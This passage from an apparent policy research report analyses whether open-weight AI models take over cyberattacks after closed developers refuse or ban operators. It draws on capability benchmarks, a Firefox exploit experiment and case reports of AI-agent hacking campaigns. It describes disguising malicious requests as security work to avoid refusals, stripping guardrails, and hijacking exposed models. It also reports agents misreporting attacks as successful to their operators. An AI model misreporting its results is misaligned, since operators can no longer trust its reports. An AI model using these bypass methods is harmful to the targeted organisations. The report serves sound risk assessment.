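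Anthropic's tests put GLM-5.3 closest to the frontier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued that GLM-5.3's release is dangerous, so it has an interest in a high score. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete ExploitBench exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. On 100 tasks from Anthropic's own benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Closed models have also improved since April, and a post on the personal blog jyn.dev puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 100% on ExploitBench.

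| Open-weight model | Test | Nearest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro (April 2026) | AISI, narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| V4-Pro (April 2026) | AISI, The Last Ones | Below Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Over 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, narrow tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
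| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI, hacking overall | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Anthropic's complete exploits, via Kumari | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 4 to 5 months |

### How much the set-up matters

A model's score also depends on its harness, its instructions and the time it has. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. The programming scores CAISI reports also tend to be lower than other testers', which it attributes to differences in instructions, harness and token budget. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench rose from 21.4% in its first report to 24% in the joint report.

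Extra time can make a bigger difference. In Z.ai's ExploitGym results, raising the time limit from two hours to six increased the number of tasks GLM-5.3 completed from 105 to 130, and Kimi K3's total from 36 to 70. Kimi K3 still completed fewer tasks in six hours than GLM-5.3 did in two.

An operator banned by a closed developer can also split the work among several open-weight models. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, ran V4-Pro and an earlier GLM model on ten simulated break-ins. V4-Pro was weaker, but it approached the problems differently, so the two models could do more together than the GLM model could alone.

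None of these figures isolates the effect of the harness, but changes of a few percentage points are small compared with the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview. A harness might help most on long attacks, where a model may be able to do individual steps but not sustain an operation. GTG-1002's harness helped with this by dividing up the work and keeping track of it between sessions. For attackers with a similar harness, the four-month lag AISI reported on narrow tasks may be a better guide than the seven-month lag on the range.

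### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

In autumn 2026 Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 against current versions of Firefox. The browser's source code is public, so a security fix is often visible before the update reaches users. Someone who studies the fix can work out the flaw and attack people who don't have the update yet.

The Russian technology site iXBT describes the experiment in *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Epoch's researchers told GLM-5.3 which version of Firefox to attack and gave it the public code changes made since that version came out. The model picked out the security fixes, chose which flaws to use and combined them into an attack that got through the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes Epoch as saying that the resulting website could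 copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it.

The method worked on all six Firefox releases between September 17 and October 26, and the model took 12 to 48 hours to develop each attack. Astera's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox* puts the computing cost of a trial at about $1,000.

In each of the six successes, GLM-5.3 rediscovered the same previously unpublished flaw and used it to escape the sandbox. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the October 27 release of Firefox. The experiment therefore shows that the model could repeatedly find one way out, but not whether it could find another. Epoch also spent about $100,000 on similar attempts against Chrome, which failed.

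Anthropic had more success with Chrome, but its researchers started the model much closer to a working exploit. Kumari reports that they gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one. The model combined the two into an exploit after eight hours of work and 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40. Finding a suitable set of flaws may therefore be much of the difficulty.

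The nearest comparison for a closed model is a test in which Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox patches to Mythos Preview, which produced eight working exploits. The two results don't show which model is better, because Anthropic counted individual patches, whereas Epoch counted whole releases, and GLM-5.3 could choose the most promising fixes in each.

Lambert points out that finding Epoch's exploit is one step among several, and that a criminal would also have to set up a website to deliver it. Victims would have to visit the site before their browsers updated, and the criminal would have to keep it running after security companies noticed it. Because the exploit copies files, the criminal would also need to know which ones are worth taking and how to make money from them. Epoch's researchers also set the goal and prepared the environment, and Astera cautions that the result doesn't mean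 any user could repeat the attack. Still, criminals have long known how to run malicious websites, whereas writing the exploit used to require scarce expertise.

### Undefended networks and older abilities

The simulated networks are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. UK AISI and CAISI note that The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software. A model faces no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers deliberately left a route to the end. On a defended network, a careless action at step 3 might alert a security team that shuts the attacker out before step 4. The two institutes therefore limit their conclusion about Kimi K3 to cases where someone directs the model and gives it initial access to small, weakly defended and vulnerable systems.

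The absence of defenders affects the absolute results more than the comparison, since open-weight and closed models attack the same undefended network. But if closed models are also better at avoiding detection, open-weight models would lag behind them by longer on defended targets than the tests measured. The operator of an automated campaign can also choose targets. Someone trying 1,000 organisations doesn't need to get into the best defended ones, and many small businesses have nobody watching the network at night.

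Another limitation of capability lag is that it measures the distance to the best closed model and does not measure the capability a particular crime requires. GTG-1002 ran its campaign in September 2025, two months before Opus 4.5 came out. If GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.5 on long attacks, it is probably at least as capable as the Claude model the group used. An operator who wanted to repeat that campaign in June 2026 may have had a good enough open-weight model, however far ahead Mythos Preview was by then.

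Once an open-weight model is good enough for a given crime, its lag behind closed models no longer offers protection, even if closed models keep improving. The lag matters most for attacks that only the newest models can manage. AISI describes it as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have something similar. AISI also warns against applying its results to other abilities, so its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag shouldn't be applied to fraud or influence operations. Some frauds may need only fluent messages sent patiently over time, which much older models could already produce.

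### What an attempt costs

At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on AISI's range cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI also compared pairs of models on narrow tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

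An attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. In the worked example, more attempts could make up for a lower success rate, and at these prices the cost of computing would hardly limit the number of attempts. But repetition helps only when failures are partly due to chance. Ten more runs may help a model that completes the range one time in ten, but would be of little use if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

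These prices apply to hosted services. An attacker who wants to keep prompts from the host needs hardware to run the model. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which take up roughly 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than an ordinary computer has. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Irregular. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud data-centre chips. A criminal could rent the same kind of machine, but the rental company would have a customer to identify, even if it never looked at the prompts. Smaller models like GLM-5.3-Flash reduce the hardware cost but are somewhat less capable.

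### What the models refuse

Capability tests usually measure closed models with their system-level safeguards turned off. CAISI, for example, disabled the classifiers and other such safeguards on Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. Attackers have to choose between an open-weight model and a closed model with its safeguards running, so the published scores overstate the advantage of staying with a closed model.

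The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused offensive hacking tasks so consistently that SaferAI, a nonprofit testing the model, couldn't finish the benchmark. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, nor any of the biology tasks that could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

CAISI's results for the same model were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when the testers tried publicly known jailbreaks. It refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that stated no criminal purpose. The wording probably explains much of the difference from SaferAI's finding. A model that refuses requests containing the word "steal" can still build a tool for stealing when the request looks like ordinary security work. GTG-1002 had used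 a similar disguise on Claude. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models in CAISI's tests, but much more often than US ones.

Other testers met little resistance. UK AISI says safeguards hardly impeded its work, although V4-Pro occasionally refused a narrow task, mainly in reverse engineering. In tests by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place, so it describes the results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. According to Kumari, Anthropic found that weakening GLM-5.3's refusals left most of its normal performance intact.

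The safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of general-purpose ways around those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can fix such weaknesses for every user at once.

### Safeguards meant to survive release

Some researchers are trying to build protection into the weights themselves, so that it stays in place after a download. The French developer Mistral has taken a different approach with Shieldstral, a separate filter for text and images, according to The Next Web. It could help companies that host open-weight models block misuse, but self-hosting users can leave it out.

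Filtering the training data is the most developed approach. The developer removes documents about a dangerous subject before training, so the model never learns the material. Refusal training teaches a model to withhold knowledge it still has, and tampering can undo this. Someone who tampers with a model trained on filtered data also has to supply the missing knowledge.

Several teams have substantially reduced models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons by filtering training data, according to a review by Casper and colleagues. A filtering system by O'Brien and colleagues added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Wallace and colleagues applied a filter to OpenAI's gpt-oss and found the filter ineffective. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work when it removes a whole field of science or engineering,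 but not for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as toxicity. Results are difficult to compare because developers often don't say how much data they removed.

Hacking may be the hardest case for data filtering. An attacker needs largely the same knowledge to exploit a flaw as a programmer needs to fix it, and Casper and colleagues say it remains an open question whether filtering can separate the two. Removing everything about vulnerabilities would probably make a model worse at programming, which is one of the main reasons people pay for these models. Modular training tries to confine dangerous knowledge to a separate part of the model, which the developer can leave out of the public release. It would face the same problem if writing software and breaking into it draw on the same skills.

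Filtering the original training data may not be enough if a model can acquire hacking ability afterwards, as GLM-5.3 may have done. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all the improvement to post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Z.ai says hacking ability grew faster than it expected during this stage. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, so the growth wasn't entirely a side effect of learning to program. Even if a developer leaves hacking practice out of its own post-training, it can't stop someone else from further training the published weights on it.

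Developers can also train a model to resist tampering, or try to make it unlearn specific information. Casper and colleagues warn that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model, so these techniques can only make tampering harder. That makes switching to these models harder too, but a single well-equipped person could remove the safeguards once and publish the altered weights for everyone else.

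## Case reports of automated campaigns

Controlled tests leave out the operators, who have to choose a model, pick targets and exploit any access they gain. For a long time, public reports added little to what the tests showed. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* mentioned some reported cyberattacks using DeepSeek's models but few concrete examples of serious harm. By October 2026, security companies had published detailed accounts of several automated hacking campaigns that used DeepSeek's models.

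A case report is evidence about displacement only if it identifies the model, where it ran, and whether the operator had tried a closed model first. How autonomous the campaign was and what it achieved also matter, because an operator who moves to an open-weight model and achieves nothing with it hasn't caused any of the harm that restrictions on closed models prevented. Most investigators also sell protection against these attacks, so readers need to know what evidence the investigators had.

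### An operator who preferred DeepSeek

Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the best candidate for a case of displacement. Its report, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* dates to July 30, 2026, describes a Chinese-speaking operator in Zhuhai who attacked whatever looked vulnerable. The operator ran Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, with a DeepSeek model and sent it instructions over Telegram.

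Unit 42 could see all this because the agent mistakenly exposed the operator's whole workspace to the internet. In response to a Telegram command, it started a file server in the operator's home directory instead of an isolated folder. The researchers recovered API keys, target lists, the agent's session logs and the settings of each AI tool.

A session from May 7 best shows what the agent did alone. Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the operator beyond the initial task. The agent began with a known flaw in a tool for building AI applications, downloaded public attack code and found 84 installations online. It identified one vulnerable target, but the target's settings blocked the attack. The agent decided that the product wasn't worth more effort, compared ten product families, and moved on to a workflow program with 25,209 exposed installations in China. It sampled about 100 of them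 and found three running vulnerable versions, but none had the public form that the attack needed.

In all, the operator tried to exploit more than 460 targets through a mix of autonomous and manual work. Every breach that Unit 42 confirmed came from the manual work. The operator stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers that programmers use for interactive code. The true total may be higher, because the operator also attacked an unknown number of other machines and deleted the list of them.

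Andy Piazza of Unit 42 said AI had let the operator "dramatically increase the speed and scale" of the campaigns. The logs are better evidence of speed than of results. Unit 42 says the agent did hundreds of hours of manual target analysis in minutes, but hundreds of hours seems too high an estimate for checking software versions at about 40 addresses, even including the earlier research.

Unit 42 also argues that the autonomous attacks failed only narrowly, since nothing but the targets' settings stopped them. The sample size lends this some support. Even with no successes in about 100 systems, as many as 3% of the 25,209, or roughly 750, could be exploitable if the sample was representative. An operator who let the agent continue might well have broken into one.

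### Why the operator chose it

Unit 42 infers that the operator picked DeepSeek because it was the most permissive option. It writes that controls on Western models "likely" limited their usefulness for autonomous attacks, and that this "likely" led to the choice. The best support for this explanation comes from OpenAI, which confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and that, after continued attempts, it had disabled an account it believes is linked to the campaign. OpenAI disabled the account before Unit 42 shared its findings, but Unit 42 doesn't give the date, so the operator may have settled on DeepSeek before the ban.

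The operator's history in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool, is less helpful. Its ten entries over three sessions are connection tests, checks of the selected model and one request to install software. None of them would have given Claude a reason to refuse.

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, is harder to rule out as a contributor. The operator gave it full access to the folders for developing exploits but turned off local storage of its answers, so Unit 42 recovered no conversations and can't verify what Codex did. Unit 42 calls the overlap between those folders and the successful campaigns "notable". If Codex helped with those campaigns, a closed model contributed to the confirmed breaches while the open-weight model achieved none, which would be the opposite of displacement.

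The operator also had reasons to use DeepSeek that were unrelated to refusals, including price. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was far cheaper than Claude Opus in AISI's tests, and AI Central's *The Middle Kingdom Moves* (2026) reports a 75% discount on V4-Pro that covered the date of the recorded session. Unit 42 doesn't specify which DeepSeek model the operator used, but the company's other models were cheap too. Familiarity may also have mattered, since the operator maintained a separate program that used DeepSeek to pick out exploitable flaws from security news. DeepSeek was also easy to reach, whereas the operator connected to Claude and Codex through a third-party proxy. Unit 42 interprets the proxy as an attempt to avoid being traced, but people in China need a workaround like this anyway, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its service there.

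The operator used DeepSeek's own API and didn't need the weights. DeepSeek could have logged the prompts, refused them or closed the account, as OpenAI did. If DeepSeek had kept its weights secret and run the same permissive service, the campaign could still have gone ahead. The open weights would have mattered only if DeepSeek had banned the operator, who could then have run the same model through another host or on rented hardware.

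Even if OpenAI's refusals led the operator to switch to DeepSeek, the recovered session adds nothing to the displacement rate, because DeepSeek's autonomous attacks produced no breaches. The manual attacks did produce breaches, but they used conventional methods that the operator might have used without AI.

### The Cairn campaign

In a later campaign, the agents did break into their targets. Snorre Fagerland describes in *Inside Cairn* (2026) how he found it while working at the security company NorForge. Another firm, Gambit Security, had reported in September 2026 that criminals were using several AI harnesses, including Cairn. Fagerland searched the internet for Cairn control panels and found that many had no password. He judged more than 20 likely to be malicious. A single Chinese-speaking group appeared to run 14 of these, which held over 1,100 attack projects in total.

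Cairn is an open-source harness for general problem-solving, and its author says it was not intended for hacking. The operator gives each project a starting point and a goal. Agents record their discoveries and planned next steps on a board that every agent on the project can read, and the operator can add hints. This design addresses a weakness that Irregular and AISI suspected in open-weight models, difficulty keeping a long operation on course.

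The campaign began on September 25, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mainly online shops in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia, and had succeeded with more than 100. The operator's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. A successful intrusion typically took about 23 hours. In one case the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems, found a control panel and worked for hours on a subtle flaw in how it processed data. They then reported running commands on the server. Fagerland, who has nearly three decades of experience, said it was "not script kiddie stuff".

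The Cairn agents' persistence is striking because DeepSeek's V4-Pro had done poorly on long attacks in AISI's tests. But AISI's test required a whole attack from inside a network, whereas the Cairn agents had to gain a foothold on a website and could stop once they had one. They could also fail at nine sites out of ten and still succeed overall, while an attacker who needs to get into a particular bank has to succeed at that bank.

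Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or $50 for each successful intrusion, including the cost of failures. *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the average task cost about $5, including failed and abandoned ones, and that about 10% of attacks succeeded on average in the groups he studied. The 10% is only a rough guide because the groups had different tasks. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that the total is an estimate, not a confirmed bill. The total also excludes the servers and the work of building the pipeline that fed targets to the agents.

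A success rate near 10% can inform estimates of displacement only if it is compared with how the operator would have done on the same sites with a closed model. At $5 a task, another 1,000 attempts would cost about $5,000, so computing costs would barely restrain an operator like this one.

The extent of the damage from the breaches is unclear. The group seems to have wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems that it could use to make money later. Reuters identified some of the victims by examining the Cairn records itself. The farm-equipment maker Deere said it had taken remedial action and had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. The home-appliance maker SharkNinja said the attack hit a separate product support site. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a site run by a supplier. Two smaller businesses acknowledged being compromised,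 and the other victims Reuters contacted didn't reply. Reuters couldn't determine how much data the group had taken, if any.

### Whether Claude Code means Claude

Press accounts differ on which models the Cairn group used. Reuters describes an apparent mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, refers to "Claude Code models", which suggests that the group used Anthropic's models. TechRadar reports that the group probably used Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, but that this is very difficult to establish.

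Claude Code is a harness that normally runs Claude, but the user can connect a different model. AI Central describes instructions published by DeepSeek for replacing Claude's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models with its own in every role. A user can complete the setup in under a minute.

The strongest clue to the model used in the Cairn case is the name of a software component in the data that NorForge examined, "claudecode_deepseek-v4.1-flash". *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* reports that Fagerland takes it to mean Claude Code combined with V4.1 Flash, an inexpensive DeepSeek model. The operator typed the name, so it isn't proof. The low estimated cost would also fit a DeepSeek model, but the estimate may assume DeepSeek's prices, in which case it adds no independent support.

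On this evidence, Anthropic most likely supplied only the harness. If so, the prompts went to whoever hosted the DeepSeek model, and Anthropic could not have refused them or noticed a pattern. The token costs suggest a hosted service but don't identify the host. The case also suggests that switching models can be very easy, since an operator who lost access to Claude could keep using Claude Code with another model.

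Hunt.io's *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026) describes a server that the threat-intelligence company found in June, with 2,431 files open to anyone. These included stolen source code, attack scripts and hundreds of files of AI output, with activity dated June 8 to 12. The operators had broken into a Thai government system and taken employees' names and national ID numbers. They had also compromised two Taiwanese companies and an Afghan government application for citizens' complaints, and extracted administrator account data from a payment platform. Their activity against US government bodies was limited to scanning systems and preparing fake web pages.

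Hunt.io calls this a "two-model split", in which Claude Code carried out the work and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did the reasoning. *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Paganini, 2026) also describes two models dividing the work. But Claude Code is a harness, and running commands on a model's instructions is its normal function. The evidence Hunt.io presents for Claude's role, such as Claude Code's version number, session records and instruction file, would look the same if DeepSeek were the only model. Some requests may still have gone to Claude, but the published account can be explained without them.

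People did more of the work here than in the Cairn campaign. Test entries in the Thai database showed that someone had worked in it directly, and inconsistent folder names suggested that several operators worked independently. Hunt.io reports that AI was involved in scouting, exploit development and phishing, but does not estimate how much of the work it did. The confirmed breaches therefore show that the operators used an open-weight model in a successful intrusion campaign, but not that they needed it.

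### A harness with interchangeable models

Hunt.io's *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), published in September, describes a separate campaign that provides better evidence of combined use. The operator's harness, SecFlow, turned short objectives into jobs for specialised agents. It had five model profiles covering Claude, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, and could switch between them without changing how it assigned tasks. One profile ran a model labelled as DeepSeek inside Anthropic's agent software, which is direct evidence that the harness and model were separate.

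SecFlow could reach DeepSeek and Qwen through their developers' official services. It also had private relays for Claude and DeepSeek under a domain the operator controlled. A relay named for one model may forward requests to another, but the workspace also contained saved records of Claude and Qwen sessions. If the requests reached the real Claude, Anthropic had some chance of detecting them, as it does with stolen keys and resold accounts.

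The campaign compromised a government office system in Fengtai, a district of Beijing, where the operator obtained 822 account records and some patient information. It also reached data on an education AI platform and gained full control of the database behind a university's campus cards. Hunt.io emphasises that AI organised the work, but the break-ins relied on conventional scripts, public exploit code and leaked passwords. Hunt.io doesn't attribute individual breaches to particular models, so it is unclear whether losing access to Claude would have hindered the operator.

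The SecFlow records also show that agents can mislead their operators. One agent claimed a successful attack without adequate evidence, and the harness kept assigning work that assumed the attack had succeeded, even as more than 27 follow-up tests failed. Claude had also overstated its findings for GTG-1002. The Cairn total therefore calls for caution, because a project can be marked as complete based on an agent's report that it has planted a backdoor in a site. Victims have acknowledged only a handful of the 100 or more breaches.

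CloudSEK, another security company, found a similar arrangement in the exposed home folder of a Chinese-speaking operator who was stealing from cryptocurrency organisations. The operator ran Claude Code, Codex and two open-source agents, Hermes and pi, side by side with all approval prompts turned off, and supervised them over Telegram. All four are harnesses. Claude Code and Codex come from closed developers, while Hermes and pi can work with many models, so the list alone doesn't establish how the operator divided the work between closed and open-weight models.

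Reports that name only a commercial tool can be just as uninformative. Gambit Security found in August that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, a programming tool, to break into seven organisations. Cursor offers models from several developers, so readers can't tell from its name which developer's safeguards applied.

### Influence operations

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help a user linked to China with an influence operation, which apparently went ahead anyway. The hacking cases don't include a refusal followed by a continued operation. But the fact that this operation continued doesn't show what replaced ChatGPT, which could have been an open-weight model, another closed model or human writers.

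The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future reported in 2025 that CopyCop, a Russian influence network, ran its own models based on Llama, Meta's open-weight model family. This is the only case here that clearly involves self-hosting, which meant that no outside host could see the network's prompts.

Self-hosting doesn't prove that CopyCop moved because a closed developer had shut it out. A network could also self-host to avoid a future ban, keep its plans private, or save money on a large volume of articles. Moving to avoid a future ban would still be displacement for policy purposes, because controls on closed models would have caused it. It would be very hard to detect, though, because investigators would have no refusal or banned account to find.

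Llama was capable enough for this purpose, although more capable model families were available in 2025. One error can ruin a long attack, but a bad article or comment has little effect on the others. If 90% of a model's articles are usable, an operator who wants 900 can generate 1,000 and discard the rest. A better model with 99% usable articles would save the operator some editing.

Mistakes are also easier to fix in text than in exploits. An article with an awkward sentence can still circulate, and an editor who knows nothing about AI can fix it, whereas an almost correct exploit usually does nothing. The text only needs to pass as ordinary news or an ordinary comment to someone scrolling past. Models could do this years before the current open-weight releases, so open-weight models' capability lag makes little difference to this part of the work.

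Older and smaller models are also easier to run privately. An 8-billion-parameter model, the size of the smaller Llama 3 models, takes up about 8 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and fits on a good gaming computer, whereas GLM-5.3 is far too large for one. A modest propaganda operation can therefore host a model this size itself, though self-hosting may be impractical for a small hacking group that wants the strongest open-weight model.

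Capability could matter more in operations that go beyond producing text. An agent that runs a fake persona for months has to remember what it has told people, respond to events and avoid the platform's detection systems. A model that is more persuasive in long conversations might also change more minds. But an influence operation also needs accounts, websites and an audience, which a stronger model doesn't supply.

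### Substitution, combined use or neither

The table sets out the cases that have enough detail to compare.

| Case | Model | Where it ran | Closed model tried first? | Autonomy | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42's operator | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own service | OpenAI refused requests and banned an account, order unknown | Agent chose targets and attacks alone, breaches were manual | No autonomous breaches, 3 data thefts and commands on 11 servers by hand | Files the agent exposed, OpenAI's confirmation |
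| Cairn group | Probably DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Probably a hosted service | Unknown | Almost complete after brief instructions | Over 100 of 1,200 sites, few confirmed by victims | Control panels without passwords, Reuters' checks |
| Hunt.io, June | DeepSeek V4-Pro, Claude uncertain | Unknown | Unknown | AI work mixed with hands-on work | Thai and Afghan government systems, several companies | Open server |
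| Hunt.io, SecFlow | Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen profiles | Official services and private relays | Unknown | Agents worked from short objectives | Government office, education platform, university | Five open servers |
| China-linked influence operation | ChatGPT refused, replacement unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Apparently continued | OpenAI's account |
| CopyCop | Llama-based | Self-hosted | Not established by the self-hosting | Unclear | Effect on readers unknown | Recorded Future's research |

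None of these cases fully demonstrates substitution by an open-weight model. The evidence in Unit 42's case shows refusals and the use of a second model, but not the order of events or any harm from the autonomous attacks. In OpenAI's influence case, the order is established but the second model is not. Both cases are still more consistent with substitution than with a refusal ending the activity. Unit 42's explanation of the operator's choice is plausible, but it is an inference about one person who had several other reasons to prefer DeepSeek.

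SecFlow is the best example of combined use, or at least of preparation for it. Its operator could select another profile after a ban, so a ban on Claude would probably interrupt the work for only minutes. CloudSEK's operator may belong in the same category. The Cairn group and Hunt.io's operators from June probably combined a closed developer's harness with an open-weight model. This differs from using two models because the closed developer receives no prompts to monitor. As evidence on displacement, these two cases and CopyCop show only that operators used an open-weight model.

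Cost may explain much of this use. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Forlini that attackers can turn to open models that are cheaper and similarly capable, though potentially harder to set up. An operator who wants 1,200 attempts for $5,000 may never consider an expensive closed model. Loosening the controls on Claude wouldn't change that operator's choice, so the resulting harm doesn't count as displacement.

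All the hackers known to have used DeepSeek in these reports were Chinese speakers. For them, DeepSeek's models are domestic products that have documentation in their language and don't require a proxy. Their preference for DeepSeek is therefore weak evidence about what a fraud ring in Nigeria or Romania would do after a ban from OpenAI. A Russian- or English-speaking group that moved from a closed model to a Chinese one would be stronger evidence, because it would have fewer reasons to start with a Chinese model.

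The way investigators found these operators also skews the sample. Unit 42, NorForge, Hunt.io and CloudSEK all relied on servers or control panels that someone had left open. Fagerland found no obvious state-sponsored activity on the Cairn panels and assumes that such groups know how to secure them. The other main source of evidence is developers of closed models, who see only the activity on their own services. A careful group that ran an open-weight model on its own hardware would appear in neither set of records, although bans on closed models would affect it least.

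## Surveys of self-hosted models and criminal markets

Surveys cover far more machines and people than case reports do, but in less detail. Researchers have scanned the internet for exposed models, set up decoys to see who tries to use them, and read what offenders write to each other on forums.

### Models left open to the internet

In January 2026, SentinelLABS and Censys published the results of 293 days of scanning for Ollama, a free program that runs open-weight models on the user's own hardware. By default Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it is installed on, but changing one setting opens it to everyone. The scan found 175,108 exposed machines in 130 countries. The researchers saw 36% of them only once, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity, so the number available at any one time was much lower than the total.

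The researchers could read the system prompt, the standing instructions for how a model should behave, for about a quarter of the models. They judged that 7.5% of those models could enable harmful activity, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. That is just under 2% of all the models they observed, but the share among the other three-quarters is unknown. The harms they considered ranged from hacking and fraud to hate speech and gore, so only some of the 7.5% is relevant to automated campaigns.

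Reuters reports hundreds of cases in which someone had explicitly removed the guardrails. SentinelLABS found at least 201 such machines, or about one in 870. It counted only machines with a visible prompt based on a standard "uncensored" template, so it would have missed models trained not to refuse, which need no special prompt. Some people who remove guardrails, though, want to write violent fiction or test their own security.

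The scan also missed machines that weren't exposed, such as those behind a password or firewall or running Ollama with its default setting, and those using other software. A competent criminal's machine is therefore among the least likely to be in the data. The scan read settings, not conversations, so it couldn't show whether anyone had used a particular machine for crime, or whether that person owned it. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne told Reuters that some of the use was "obviously criminal" and compared the problem to an iceberg. He may be right, but the published percentages measure only what the machines could do, so they can't confirm it.

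Most of the models were small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on about a quarter of the machines. GLM-5.3 is more than 50 times as large. Nearly half the machines advertised the ability to call other software, which an agent needs, but models with 8 to 14 billion parameters are probably better suited to writing spam than to breaking into a company's network.

### Using someone else's model

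Attackers look for unprotected AI services. In summer 2026 the security company Symantec ran a honeypot, a decoy that posed as one. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, the honeypot logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from visitors checking which models were available, trying stolen API keys or looking for configuration files.

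One visitor sent the decoy the complete instructions for an attack agent. The operators expected a working model to search for targets, exploit common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners, taking up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Symantec captured the instructions but did not run them, so they are good evidence of what the operators intended but not of whether a hijacked model could have carried out the attack. Sysdig (2026) describes a real case from June 12, in which an attacker used an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* (2026) also reports attackers using exposed AI services against live third parties without the service owners' knowledge.

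Other decoys have produced similarly large totals, which are easy to misread:

- Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a decoy that received over 113,000 requests in a month. Only 23% of them were aimed at AI, and in the final week there were 175 attempts to hijack the model. If traffic was steady, that is about 3% of the week's AI-related requests.
- GreyNoise recorded more than 91,000 sessions in three months, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), but nearly 81,000 of them fell within 11 days.
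- Pillar Security recorded 35,000 sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* says the company traced them to a supply chain that finds exposed services, checks that they work and makes money from the access.

The totals show that people are searching for models to hijack, but they can't be converted into a number of attackers. A single scanner can send thousands of requests, and some of these companies count requests while others count sessions.

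Hijacking is an alternative to self-hosting that offers some of the same advantages without the hardware. The victim pays for the electricity or the tokens, and any ban applies to the victim's account. In the worked example, a switching cost equal to 35 breaches kept the attacker on the closed model, and hijacking would remove most of that cost. However, the attacker loses control, because the owner can read the prompts or switch the machine off. Symantec's operators exposed their whole method to a security company. A spammer can accept that risk and move to another machine, but an intelligence service has good reason to buy its own.

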